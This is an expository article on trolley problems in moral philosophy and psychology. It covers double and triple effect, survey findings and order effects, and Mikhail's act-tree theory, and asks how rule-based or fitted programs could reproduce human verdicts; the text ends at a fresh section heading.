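# Computational models of human judgment in trolley problems

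## What are trolley problems, and what would count as reproducing people's answers?

A trolley problem is a case in which an agent can save several people from a runaway trolley by an act that kills one. Philosophers began writing such cases in the late 1960s to test moral principles, and psychologists later put them to thousands of people. Since the late 2000s, researchers have also written programs that give verdicts on these cases and compared the verdicts with people's answers. Some programs apply hand-written principles, while others extract a pattern from a record of human answers. Since about 2020, researchers have also given the cases to large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in words.

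### The six cases

The runaway vehicle first appeared in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each would kill one person to save five, but Foot thought it plain that the driver should steer towards the one man and that most of us would be appalled at the judge. She wanted to know what makes the difference.

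The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name in 1976. According to Frances Kamm's *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), the same article included a case in which a bystander stops the trolley by pushing a fat man into its path. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Thomson replaced the driver in the original story with a passer-by at a switch and added a version in which the side track loops back to the main one.

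Experimenters now use a set of six trolley problems. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* gives the full stories, taken from John Mikhail's research on moral judgment. In each, the trolley's conductor has fainted, five people on the track cannot get off in time, and someone nearby can intervene.

- Switch: a man can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
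- Footbridge: a man on a bridge over the track can shove the person next to him into the trolley's path. The body will stop the trolley.
- Loop: a switch turns the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the main one. A man stands on the loop, and his body will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape.
- Man-in-front: a switch turns the trolley onto a side track where a heavy object will slow it. A man happens to be standing in front of the object.
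- Drop Man: a switch drops a man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, and his body stops it.
- Collapse Bridge: a switch brings down the footbridge, and the wreckage stops the trolley. A man is standing on the bridge at the time.

In every case, one man dies if the agent acts, and five people die if the agent does nothing. The question is whether the act is morally permissible.

Most people accept the act in Switch and reject the one in Footbridge, but the two cases differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why. In Footbridge, the agent pushes the victim, moves him into danger instead of moving the danger to him, and needs his body to stop the trolley. The other four cases help separate these features. Drop Man is the same as Footbridge, except that the agent uses a switch to drop the man instead of pushing him. Collapse Bridge keeps the switch and the fall, but the bridge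 stops the trolley instead of the man's body. Loop and Man-in-front are the most similar pair. They have the same kind of switch, the same detour and the same death, and differ only in what slows the trolley, which is the man's body in Loop and the object behind him in Man-in-front.

The Loop and Man-in-front stories also differ slightly in wording, because Loop describes the man as a "heavy object" and Man-in-front does not. May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, reports that the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich suspected this phrase alone could make the victim in Loop seem less human, and so change people's answers.

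Thomson's test for what the pairs have in common is to imagine that the one man vanishes just before the agent acts. In Switch, Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge, the five survive anyway. In Footbridge, Loop and Drop Man, the five die because nothing is left to stop the trolley. This is the distinction between means and side effects. A harm is a means if the agent reaches the goal through it, and a side effect if the agent would reach the goal without it.

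### Double effect and triple effect

The principle that most often turns this distinction into a verdict is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. It permits some harms as foreseen side effects of a greater good and forbids the same harms as intended means to it. Catholic moralists wrote it as a checklist, which suits a programmer well. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, one of two in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, comes to this:

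1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The reason for accepting the bad effect is serious enough, which usually means that the good outweighs the harm.

All four conditions must hold. Some writers add that the agent must look for a less harmful way to do the same good, but this makes no difference here because the six stories rule out any such way. Throwing the switch in Switch meets the conditions because the act is neutral, the agent would be glad to find the side track empty, and five lives outweigh one. The shove in Footbridge fails the third condition because the man's being hit is what saves the five. On the usual reading, it also fails the second.

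The usual reading of Footbridge runs into a difficulty, because the man's body stops the trolley and his death adds nothing. The agent could therefore claim that the death was only a side effect of using the body. Foot mocked this excuse with a story about potholers (cave explorers) trapped behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave. They blast him out with dynamite and explain that they never wanted to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject the excuse but would have considerable trouble saying where to draw the line. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they have no clear solution. A human reader doesn't notice the problem, but for a program, someone has to decide whether the harm is the collision or the death, and the verdict on Footbridge can depend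 on that choice.

The checklist also seems to permit too much. In another of Foot's cases, doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. The doctors do not intend the sixth patient's death or need it to save the five, and the numbers are the same as in Switch. Foot, Thomson and Kamm all think the doctors are not permitted to make the gas.

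Neither of the philosophers who supplied the cases accepted the doctrine of double effect. Foot once found the arguments for it conclusive, but later decided that a distinction between two kinds of duty explained the cases better. Her driver must choose between killing five and killing one, and should do the lesser injury. Her judge must choose between killing one and failing to help five, and should not kill, because the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. Thomson challenged that account with the case of a passer-by who would only be letting five die by doing nothing, yet who she thought was permitted to turn the trolley. In 2008 she changed her mind and accepted Foot's view. She challenged double effect with Loop, where the agent needs the man's body as much as in Footbridge, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

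Kamm responded to Loop by revising the doctrine of double effect. Her doctrine of triple effect permits an agent to act because a harm will occur, so long as the agent does not act in order to bring it about. In Loop, the agent turns the trolley to get it away from the five. The agent does this because the trolley will hit the man and therefore not come round to the five again, but does nothing extra to make it hit him.

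Kamm illustrates this with a party whose hosts want to have fun but would not go ahead if they had to clean up alone. They expect grateful guests to help, and they give the party because of that, but not in order to make the guests help. The doctrine still forbids some acts. Kamm would not allow the agent in Loop to give the trolley an extra push merely so that it hits the man. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe a variant in which the loop is empty and the agent would have to shove somebody onto it. This is also forbidden, because the shove's only purpose is to put a body in the trolley's way.

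Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, doubts that the party case resembles Loop. The goal of having fun can be separated from the washing-up. In Loop, hardly anyone's goal would be to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, since it would kill them just as surely from behind. The agent's goal is more naturally described as stopping the trolley from hitting them, and hitting the man is a means to that. Liao also resists the inference from "would do nothing extra" to "does not intend". Someone who passes nuts to a mortal enemy who has asked for them, because the enemy is fatally allergic, intends to kill the enemy, even if the person passing them would never have looked for another method. I find no reply to this in the Loop story, which describes tracks and bodies but leaves readers to supply the agent's reasons. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect,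 Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, notes that Kamm herself endorses the doctrine only with qualifications.

Applied to the six cases, the two doctrines give these results:

| Case | Do the five survive if the man vanishes? | Double effect | Triple effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Yes | Permissible | Permissible |
| Footbridge | No | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Loop | No | Impermissible | Permissible |
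| Man-in-front | Yes | Permissible | Permissible |
| Drop Man | No | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Collapse Bridge | Yes | Permissible | Permissible |

### Rules and fitted models

A rule-based system is a program that derives its verdict from explicit principles written by its designers. For Switch and Footbridge three lines are enough:

1. A harm is a means if the five would not survive without it.
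2. An act that relies on a harm as a means is impermissible.
3. Any other act is permissible if it saves more people than it kills.

The program receives an encoding, a formal description of the case that somebody has prepared, rather than the story itself. For Footbridge, the encoding might be a chain in which the push puts the man on the track, the trolley hits him, the trolley stops, and the five live. Deleting the collision breaks the chain before the five are saved, so line 1 classifies the harm as a means and line 2 yields "impermissible". In the encoding for Switch, turning the trolley starts two separate branches, one leading to the five surviving and the other to one man's death. The five still live if the collision is deleted, so the program goes on to line 3, compares five with one, and outputs "permissible".

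A learned model gets its verdicts from parameters fitted to examples, which may be human choices or text. In an invented example, a hundred people have judged each case, and someone has recorded two features of each story as 1 for yes or 0 for no.

| Case | Agent touches the man | Man's body stops the trolley | Number who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Footbridge | 1 | 1 | 20 |

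Suppose the model predicts approval as 80 + *a* × touch + *b* × body. Fitting it means finding values of *a* and *b* that bring the predictions close to the table, and here any two numbers that add up to −60 match it perfectly. In Drop Man, nobody touches the victim but his body stops the trolley, so the model predicts 80 + *b*. That is 20 if the whole drop in approval comes from the use of the body, and 80 if it all comes from the touching. The table contains no data that could separate the two effects.

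The three-line program does not have this problem. It outputs "impermissible" for Drop Man because its designer decided in advance, perhaps wrongly, that touching is irrelevant. If 40 people in a hundred turn out to approve of Drop Man, then *b* must be −40 and *a* must be −20, and the learned model has captured an influence on people's answers that the rules leave out. But it needed the extra data to do so, and it still doesn't explain why touching should matter.

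### Four standards of success

A program can "reproduce" human judgment in at least four senses. Verdict match, the easiest to check, means that the program outputs "permissible" for exactly the cases that most people judge permissible. Graded match means that its scores follow the share of people who approve, or their average rating, from case to case. Transfer means that it matches people on cases that weren't used to build or fit it. Process match means that it reaches its verdicts through the same considerations that lead people to theirs.

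A model can have a good verdict match and a poor graded match, or the reverse. Suppose 80% of people in the invented survey approve in Switch, 60% in Man-in-front, 55% in Collapse Bridge, 45% in Loop, 40% in Drop Man and 20% in Footbridge. The three-line program agrees with the majority on all six, so its verdict match is perfect. Its graded match is poor because it gives the same output for Switch and Collapse Bridge, which are 25 points apart, and opposite outputs for Collapse Bridge and Loop, which are 10 points apart. Conversely, a model whose scores are all exactly 8 points too high tracks the rise and fall of approval perfectly, but it disagrees with the majority on Loop, which it scores at 53.

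A program that stores only the six percentages has a perfect verdict match and graded match, but it has no output for a seventh case. The three-line rules have the advantage of handling any case that someone can encode, though their new answers may be wrong. For Foot's hospital gas case, they return "permissible" because the sixth patient's death is not a means of saving the other five, and five is more than one. If most people agree with Foot, Thomson and Kamm that releasing the gas is impermissible, the rules have failed to transfer.

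Process match is harder to establish, as the six stories show. In the wording that Pereira and Saptawijaya print, the statement that the heavy object is a man occurs only in Footbridge, Loop and Drop Man. A program could search for that phrase, output "impermissible" when it finds it, and agree with the invented majority on all six stories. It would even work on new stories if the same author wrote them in the same style. Yet the program would not represent death, rescue or the use of one person to save others. Rewriting the stories would reveal this. If the phrase were removed from Loop, the program's verdict would flip, but a reader who objects to stopping a trolley with a man's body would presumably still object.

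Six yes-or-no verdicts allow 2⁶, or 64, patterns, so a program that tossed a coin for each case would match the majority on all six about 1.6 percent of the time. A perfect score is less impressive than those odds imply, because anyone who writes a rule for trolley problems already knows about Switch and Footbridge and builds the rule to separate them. That leaves four open verdicts and 16 patterns. Designers can also try several rules and publish the one that works. With 64 independent random guesses at the full pattern, the chance that at least one is perfect is nearly two in three.

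The main worry is that very different rules can give the same verdicts. Double effect depends on what the agent intends, Thomson's vanishing test doesn't refer to intentions, and the phrase search uses no moral ideas, but all three permit Switch, Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge and forbid the other three cases. A perfect score on the six cases therefore can't distinguish between them. Double effect and triple effect disagree only about Loop, so using these verdicts to choose between those two depends on how people answer that one case.

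## What do people actually say?

One large web survey supplies figures for four of the six cases. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put trolley problems to about 5,000 volunteers who visited a Harvard website, the Moral Sense Test, between September 2003 and January 2004. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control story, and said whether the act in each was morally permissible. In the control story the agent could avoid any death without giving anything up, and the researchers dropped the 2.7% of visitors who approved of a death anyway. For the main comparison they counted only the first story each person read, so different people judged each case and no answer could depend on an earlier one.

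| Case | Approve | Harm is a means | Agent touches the victim | Agent creates a new threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 89% | No | No | No |
| Man-in-front | 72% | No | No | No |
| Loop | 56% | Yes | No | No |
| Footbridge | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hauser and colleagues report an effect size of 0.78 for the gap between Switch and Footbridge, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The measure is 0 when the choice of story makes no difference to the answers and 1 when it fully determines them. But the two cases differ in all three features in the table, so this gap can't establish the doctrine of double effect.

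Loop and Man-in-front differ on only one of these features, and the gap between them is smaller, at 16 points, with an effect size of 0.17. The comparison includes about 2,600 people, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Hauser and colleagues conclude that people as a group use the principle of double effect. But their Loop story calls the man a heavy object, which may account for some of the 16 points.

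Approval also differs by 17 points between Switch and Man-in-front, a gap that Hauser and colleagues do not discuss. It is as large as the gap between Loop and Man-in-front, yet Switch and Man-in-front have the same entries in every column of the table, and both are permissible under double effect for the same reason. One difference the table leaves out is that the agent in Switch is a passenger on the runaway train, while the agent in Man-in-front is out for a walk and happens to be near a switch. Perhaps people think a passenger has more right to interfere. Whatever the reason, a model that represents only whether the harm is a means will miss an influence about as strong as the one it captures.

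### Which side of one half is Loop on?

A majority of people (56%) judge Loop permissible, which matches the doctrine of triple effect and not double effect. But they approve of Loop less often than of Man-in-front, as a defender of double effect would expect. A program that forbids Loop therefore contradicts the majority verdict but correctly ranks Loop as less acceptable than Man-in-front.

The majority approving of Loop also depends on who is surveyed. In the survey, 61% of women approved of Loop, compared with 49% of men. Approval was 48% among people in their twenties and 61% among people in their sixties. A laboratory that recruited mostly young men could easily have reported that people find Loop impermissible. Approval of Man-in-front was clearly higher than approval of Loop in all of these groups, so the difference between the two cases is a more stable target for a model than whether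 a majority approves of either one.

Hauser and colleagues stress how little the pattern varied with education, religion or training. Its direction did hold across these groups, but the gap was larger among people who had studied moral philosophy. Of these, 53% approved of Loop and 78% of Man-in-front, a gap of 25 points, compared with 13 points for everyone else. The researchers tested for an effect of training only among people who had judged both cases in one session. Hardly any of those people gave different answers to the two, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect of training.

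The survey provides limited evidence about culture, even though its visitors came from 120 countries. Of the 2,646 people who judged Switch or Footbridge first, 2,218 were from the United States, and everyone answered in English. Among the 24 Indians, 88% of those who read Switch approved, and none of those who read Footbridge did. Among the 31 Brazilians, the figures were 82% and 29%. All the groups the researchers tested preferred Switch, but the Indian and Brazilian groups are too small to show how strong the preference is in either country.

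Later researchers recruited much more widely. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported answers from about 70,000 people in 42 countries. Averaged over countries, approval was 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge. The ranking matches earlier studies, but Loop now has clear majority approval and Footbridge is 40 points above the Harvard figure. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with participants in 45 countries, varying whether the agent intended the harm and whether he used physical force. Force lowered approval in every cultural cluster. In Western countries it lowered approval more when the agent intended the harm, but the evidence for this interaction was inconclusive in Eastern and Southern countries.

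### Action, intention and contact

Footbridge combines several features, and to separate them researchers need many pairs of stories in which only one feature differs. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, wrote 18 such pairs. Six pairs compared causing a harm with letting it happen, six compared a harm intended as a means with one foreseen as a side effect, and six compared harm with and without physical contact. The 332 participants rated each agent's conduct from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

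Four of the stories, all about a runaway boxcar, show the method. Comparing Drop Man with Footbridge isolates the effect of contact. In the third story, the man is already about to fall and the agent refrains from stopping him, so comparing it with Drop Man isolates the effect of action. In the fourth, a lever turns the boxcar onto a side track and, as a by-product, drops a man in front of it there. His fall does nothing to save the five, as in Collapse Bridge, so comparing this story with Drop Man isolates the effect of intention.

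Ratings moved in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The size of the difference depended heavily on the story.

| What the pair varies | Smallest difference | Largest difference | Difference in the boxcar stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action or omission | 0.26 | 1.69 | 0.70 |
| Means or side effect | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Contact or no contact | 0.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

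In the boxcar stories, touching the victim lowered ratings by twice as many points as using him. In a set of stories about burning, the order was reversed. Intending the harm lowered ratings by 1.12 points, while adding contact to an intended harm lowered them by only another 0.24. These data confirm that all three features matter, but they don't support the simple additive model, in which touching and using the body each carry a fixed penalty. Penalties estimated from the trolley stories would give the wrong predictions for the burning stories.

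### Verdicts that people can't explain

People who apply a principle consciously should be able to state it. Hauser and colleagues checked this with 597 visitors who had accepted Switch and rejected Footbridge, and who then explained why. They used a generous standard, counting an explanation as sufficient if it cited any factual difference between the stories as the basis of the judgment.

The researchers set aside 267 of the 597 replies because they were blank or added facts that were not in the stories, such as that a man's body could never stop a train. Of the remaining 330, 70% gave insufficient explanations. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others defended turning the train because five lives outweigh one and condemned the shove because killing is wrong, without noticing that either argument would reverse their answer to the other case. People who had read moral philosophy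 did better, but only 41% of them gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27% of everyone else.

Only 5.8% of people who saw both Loop and Man-in-front in one session judged them differently, so the researchers wrote to people who had seen just one of the two and had either rejected Loop or accepted Man-in-front. On average, 20 weeks passed between the two judgments. Of the 207 people who replied, a third accepted Man-in-front and rejected Loop. After the researchers removed replies with added assumptions, 23 explanations were left, and 20 of them were insufficient. With a sample that small, the true share of people who could explain themselves might be anywhere between 2% and 34%.

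Cushman and colleagues got more precise results by showing people their own two ratings with the stories side by side and asking them to explain any difference. Explanations were sufficient in 81% of cases where the stories differed in action and omission, 60% where they differed in contact, and 32% where they differed in means and side effect. In the means and side effect cases, people said they did not know how to justify their answers 22% of the time, and denied any moral difference between the stories 17% of the time.

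In both studies, the people who added facts may have been telling the truth. Perhaps they rejected Footbridge because they did not believe a body would stop the train. If so, they were judging a different case from the one on the page. Cushman and colleagues answer that such explanations, along with claims to have clicked the wrong button, followed about 9% of judgments on the means pairs and the contact pairs but only 5% on the action pairs. Mistakes and misreadings should have been equally common in all three. This is decent evidence that some people invented their reasons afterwards, but not that all of them did.

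Hauser and colleagues infer that people apply double effect without being aware of it. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) develops this into a theory that people are intuitive lawyers with tacit knowledge of legal rules. A program can therefore be tested by varying the stories one feature at a time and checking whether its output changes when people's answers do. Comparing its reasons with the ones people give is less reliable, because people's explanations often don't fit their own answers.

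### The case that came before

Hauser and colleagues counted only first answers for a good reason. A person who has just rejected Footbridge is less willing to turn the trolley in Switch. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, traced the pattern through earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% accepted Switch when it came first and 78% when it followed Footbridge. Approval of Footbridge was 48% in one order and 46% in the other, so its position made almost no difference. (It was also about four times the Harvard figure.)

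Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that the effect would be larger if each story differed only slightly from the one before. They had 50 people in Göttingen judge five cases in which a runaway train threatened three workers. Half started with Footbridge and moved through three intermediate cases to Switch, and the other half judged the cases in reverse order. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the agent should act, and they could not go back to change an answer.

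Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so order alone moved the average answer from approval to disapproval. Footbridge averaged 2.16 in both orders. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Footbridge, only three later approved of Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 later disapproved of Footbridge.

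The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2009 survey in which only 8% of philosophers thought it impermissible to turn the trolley in Switch. To test whether philosophers' judgments are steadier than other people's, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Footbridge or Drop Man, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

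| Case | Rated first | Rated second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop Man | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The averages cover both groups because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no detectable difference in how much order affected philosophers and non-philosophers. They also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the story, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order affected their answers just as much. Participants who claimed expertise on trolley problems or had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the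 samples are too small to show that order affects ethicists more.

This experiment, which had many more participants than the Göttingen study, also shows that reading Switch first makes the shove in Footbridge seem slightly less bad. Reading Footbridge first has a much stronger effect on judgments of Switch.

People's judgments of Loop, the case that separates the doctrine of double effect from that of triple effect, also depend on which case they read before it. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Putting the Trolley in Order*. According to Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, more of their participants found Loop permissible after reading Switch than after reading a story in which a button moves a bystander into the trolley's path. Liao and colleagues argue that this undermines intuitions about Loop as evidence in philosophy,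 including Thomson's use of the case against double effect. Anyone building a model to match "the human verdict on Loop" has to choose which story comes before it, and that choice may favour one doctrine over the other.

Andow then asked whether order changes what people count as a reason, or only how they weigh those reasons. In the most carefully worded of three experiments, participants said whether the one man's death was at least one moral reason against turning the trolley in Switch. Agreement was 90% when Switch came first and 78% when it followed Footbridge. This drop is surprising because people who had just rejected a killing might have been expected to give the death more importance. Fewer participants also agreed that saving the five was a reason in favour. An earlier version of the experiment found no reliable effect of order on either question, so the result needs repeating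 before anyone builds a model around it.

### Does emotion explain the pattern?

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues explain these answers in terms of emotion and reasoning instead of starting from principles. They distinguish "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge, which provoke a strong emotional reaction against the act, from "impersonal" ones such as Switch, where people are freer to reason about the number of lives. Their evidence includes brain scans from 2001 and 2004, in which cases like Footbridge were much more likely than cases like Switch to activate regions associated with emotion.

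The account fits the order effects fairly well. If a strong feeling fixes people's answer to Footbridge, reading another story first will change it little, whereas no such feeling fixes their answer to Switch. Lanteri and colleagues proposed this explanation, though they had no brain data to test it. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest instead that people look for a justification when they forbid something but seldom when they permit it. Someone who rejects Footbridge because "you must not kill an innocent person" then has the same reason to reject Switch. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be right.

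Hauser and colleagues object that emotion of this kind can't explain why approval differs between Loop and Man-in-front. The agent throws the same switch at the same distance from the victim in both cases, so a distinction between personal and impersonal acts should predict equal approval. The objection shows that the distinction is incomplete, but the difference is 16 points, which leaves plenty for emotion to explain in other cases. Drop Man, which replaces the shove in Footbridge with a lever, gives some idea of how much. On Schwitzgebel and Cushman's scale, the average ratings were 3.7 for Switch, 4.5 for Drop Man and 5.3 for Footbridge, so the lever removes half of the difference between Footbridge and Switch. The other half remains although nobody touches the victim, and it could come from the use of his body or from the creation of a new threat.

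In 2006, Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon tested the emotional account with stories in which nobody dies. A mother has forbidden her child to break teacups, and a toy truck is about to smash several of them. In one story the child diverts the truck so that it breaks a single cup, and in another the child stops it by throwing a cup at it. People were still more inclined to say that the child who threw the cup had broken the rule. Few people are horrified by a broken teacup, so strong emotion can't be necessary for the asymmetry. But Nichols and Mallon asked whether somebody had broken a rule, which is an easier question than whether killing a man is permissible, and emotion may still explain much of the asymmetry when the victim is human. Wiegmann and colleagues note that even the teacup cases showed a hint of the usual order effect.

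Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, attribute a more basic objection to those who believe in a universal moral grammar. Before readers can be appalled by Footbridge, they must work out who did what to whom, what caused the death and what the agent was trying to achieve. On this view, that analysis produces the judgment and the feeling follows. The need for the analysis is hard to dispute, and it applies to any program that receives an encoding in place of a story. But it doesn't follow that the judgment comes before the feeling, because the analysis could just as well trigger a feeling that then determines the judgment.

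### What a model has to predict

A program that returns one fixed verdict per case can't match everyone's answers. In the Harvard data, the best it can do is return the majority verdict each time, which matches 89% of people on Switch, 89% on Footbridge, 72% on Man-in-front and 56% on Loop, an average of 76.5%. Strict double effect, which forbids Loop, averages 73.5%. By this measure, a program that matches the majority in every case scores only three points higher than one that gets a case wrong, and neither accounts for the quarter or so of answers that differ from its verdicts. To account for those answers, a model has to output the share of people who give each verdict.

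A model can match the share of people who accept each case and still misrepresent how individuals answer. Suppose a model gave each simulated person a 56% chance of accepting Loop and an independent 72% chance of accepting Man-in-front. It would match the survey's shares exactly, but about 47% of its simulated people would judge the two cases differently, compared with 5.8% of real people in Hauser and colleagues' sessions. People who see both stories try to be consistent or fail to notice the difference, so a model of a person needs some way to let the first answer influence the second.

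To reproduce the order effects, a program would also need the previous case as an input. If it receives only the encoding of Switch, it must return the same output whether Switch comes first or last, so it can't match both the 4.08 and the 2.68 from Göttingen. It would have to lower its output for Switch after Footbridge by much more than it raises its output for Footbridge after Switch.

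## How can a story about a trolley be turned into something rules can judge?

An encoding of Switch must specify which events cause which, what the agent's goal is, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect, but the English text states very little of this. The legal scholar John Mikhail has given the most detailed account of how readers infer the rest. He outlined it in *Universal moral grammar* and formalized it in 2009 and in *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (Mikhail, 2011).

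### The analogy with grammar

English speakers can hear two meanings in "Anna saw the man with the telescope". Either Anna is looking through the telescope or the man is carrying it. The words are the same in both, so the difference must lie in the structure the listener gives them. Most speakers couldn't state the rules that allow both readings, but they apply them to sentences they have never heard. The linguist Noam Chomsky made it the task of linguistics to write such rules down.

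The philosopher John Rawls suggested that a theory of people's sense of justice might look like a theory of grammar. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), Mikhail tries to clarify and vindicate that suggestion, according to a review by Phelan. An early version of the theory appeared in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998), which reports three experiments with 125 people. Participants largely agreed about which acts were permissible, but they gave widely different justifications and often seemed puzzled when a small change of wording shifted their answers. Mikhail and colleagues concluded that a verdict depends on how a person mentally represents an act, not on the surface of its description. They also distinguished operative principles, which produce a person's judgments, from express principles, which the person gives when asked to explain them.

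Mikhail bases his argument for hidden rules on two observations. People readily judge cases they have never seen, so they can't be looking the answers up in a list. The stories also don't contain the ideas that people's answers seem to depend on. Switch mentions a trolley, some tracks, a switch and some men, but never describes anything as a means, an intention or a battery (the legal term for harmful or offensive contact with a person). If those ideas affect the verdict, the reader must have supplied them.

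He also argues that part of the grammar must be innate, because children receive too little teaching to have learned these rules from other people. This is the most disputed part of the theory, but a modeller can ignore it because the same rules produce the same verdicts whether they are innate, learned or programmed.

### From a story to an act tree

Mikhail's name for the steps that supply the missing ideas is "conversion rules". Each step uses the output of the one before.

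1. Temporal structure: the reader puts the events in the order in which they happen, which may not be the order of the telling.
2. Causal structure: the reader works out what brings about what, partly by unpacking the verbs. To kill is to cause to die, and a trolley kills a man on the track by hitting him, so the reader adds a collision even if the story mentions only a death.
3. Moral structure: the reader marks effects as good, bad or neutral. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
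4. Intentional structure: unless there is evidence to the contrary, the reader assumes that the agent is aiming at the good effect. With the goal settled, the reader can sort the other effects into means and side effects.
5. Deontic structure: the reader applies rules about what is forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

The first four steps produce what Mikhail calls an act tree. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who in 1970 analysed how people do one thing by doing another. Someone saves five people by turning a trolley, turns the trolley by throwing a switch, and throws the switch by moving an arm. Each "by" adds a level to the tree. The trunk holds the acts that lead to the goal, with the goal at the top, and the branches hold whatever else the agent knowingly does along the way.

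In Switch, the trunk has three levels. At the bottom the agent throws the switch, above that he turns the trolley, and at the top he prevents it from killing the five. A branch leaves the trunk at the second level, because turning the trolley also makes it hit the man on the side track. The branch continues to a battery, since the man has not agreed to be hit, and then to a homicide. The five are out of danger as soon as the trolley leaves the main track, so everything on the branch happens after the agent has reached his goal.

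The trunk for Footbridge is longer. The agent shoves the man, which is a battery, and this causes the trolley to hit him, which is a second battery. The collision stops the trolley, and that prevents it from killing the five. Only the homicide is on a branch, because the trolley would stop even if the man survived.

This gives Mikhail an answer to the problem of closeness. Even if the man's death was not part of the agent's plan, the collision was, which is a wrong in its own right. The rules don't need to specify how close a collision must be to a death before intending one counts as intending the other. *A Non-monotonic Extension of Universal Moral Grammar Theory* (Munneke and Szymanik, 2015) describes the tree differently and treats the killing as a means too. The verdict is the same either way, because a single battery on the trunk is enough to condemn the act.

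### Applying the rules to Switch, Footbridge and Loop

The deontic rules come mostly from Anglo-American law. Two prohibit intentional battery and intentional homicide. A third, the rescue principle, requires people to prevent a death if they can do so without endangering themselves or breaking a more basic rule. The doctrine of double effect works like a defence in court, justifying some acts that the prohibitions would otherwise rule out.

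Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, divides battery into parts in the same way. An accuser has to show a voluntary act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, and a resulting harmful contact. The accused can reply that the victim consented, or that the law permitted the contact, as it does in self-defence. Mikhail's early work used a shorter textbook definition, but he later came to think it was incomplete because it left out the harm and the requirement that the agent act rather than merely let something happen. The act requirement matters for the boxcar stories that Cushman and colleagues used. Someone who fails to catch a falling man has not committed battery, which fits the finding that people judge the omission less harshly than the act.

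In law, a person who knows that a contact will follow usually counts as intending it. The agent in Switch knows that the trolley will hit the man, so he needs a defence, and double effect provides one. The battery and the homicide are both on a branch, the goal is good, five lives outweigh one, and no better option exists, so the act is permissible. It isn't obligatory, because the rescue principle doesn't require anyone to save lives by committing a homicide. If the side track were empty, no other rule would forbid throwing the switch, and the agent would have to do it.

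In Footbridge, the defence fails because the agent commits two batteries as a means to his goal. The act is therefore impermissible under the rules, regardless of how five lives compare with one.

Comparing lives is easy here because the stories stipulate every outcome. For cases with uncertain outcomes, Mikhail borrows a formula from the jurist Henry Terry that has five factors: the probability of harm, the value of what is put at risk, the value of what the agent hopes to save, the probability that the act will save it, and the probability that it would be lost otherwise. This lets the theory account for people who doubt that a man's body could stop a train. They would give the shove a low chance of success and might reject it for that reason alone.

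In Loop, the agent saves the five by causing the trolley to hit the man, so the collision and the battery move from the branch to the trunk, and the act is impermissible. Mikhail's trees have only a trunk and branches, so Kamm's doctrine of triple effect would need a third position for a harm that the agent counts on but does not aim at.

Like any strict version of double effect, the theory ranks Loop below Man-in-front, as people do, but it forbids the act in Loop, which a narrow majority accepted in the Harvard survey and only about half accepted in Mikhail's own, much smaller studies. It can't explain the 45-point gap between Loop and Footbridge, because it forbids both for the same reason. A modeller could count the batteries on the trunk, one in Loop and two in Footbridge, and make the verdict worse with each. That would be a new theory, because a defence in Mikhail's system either succeeds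 or fails.

### When the story is silent about intention

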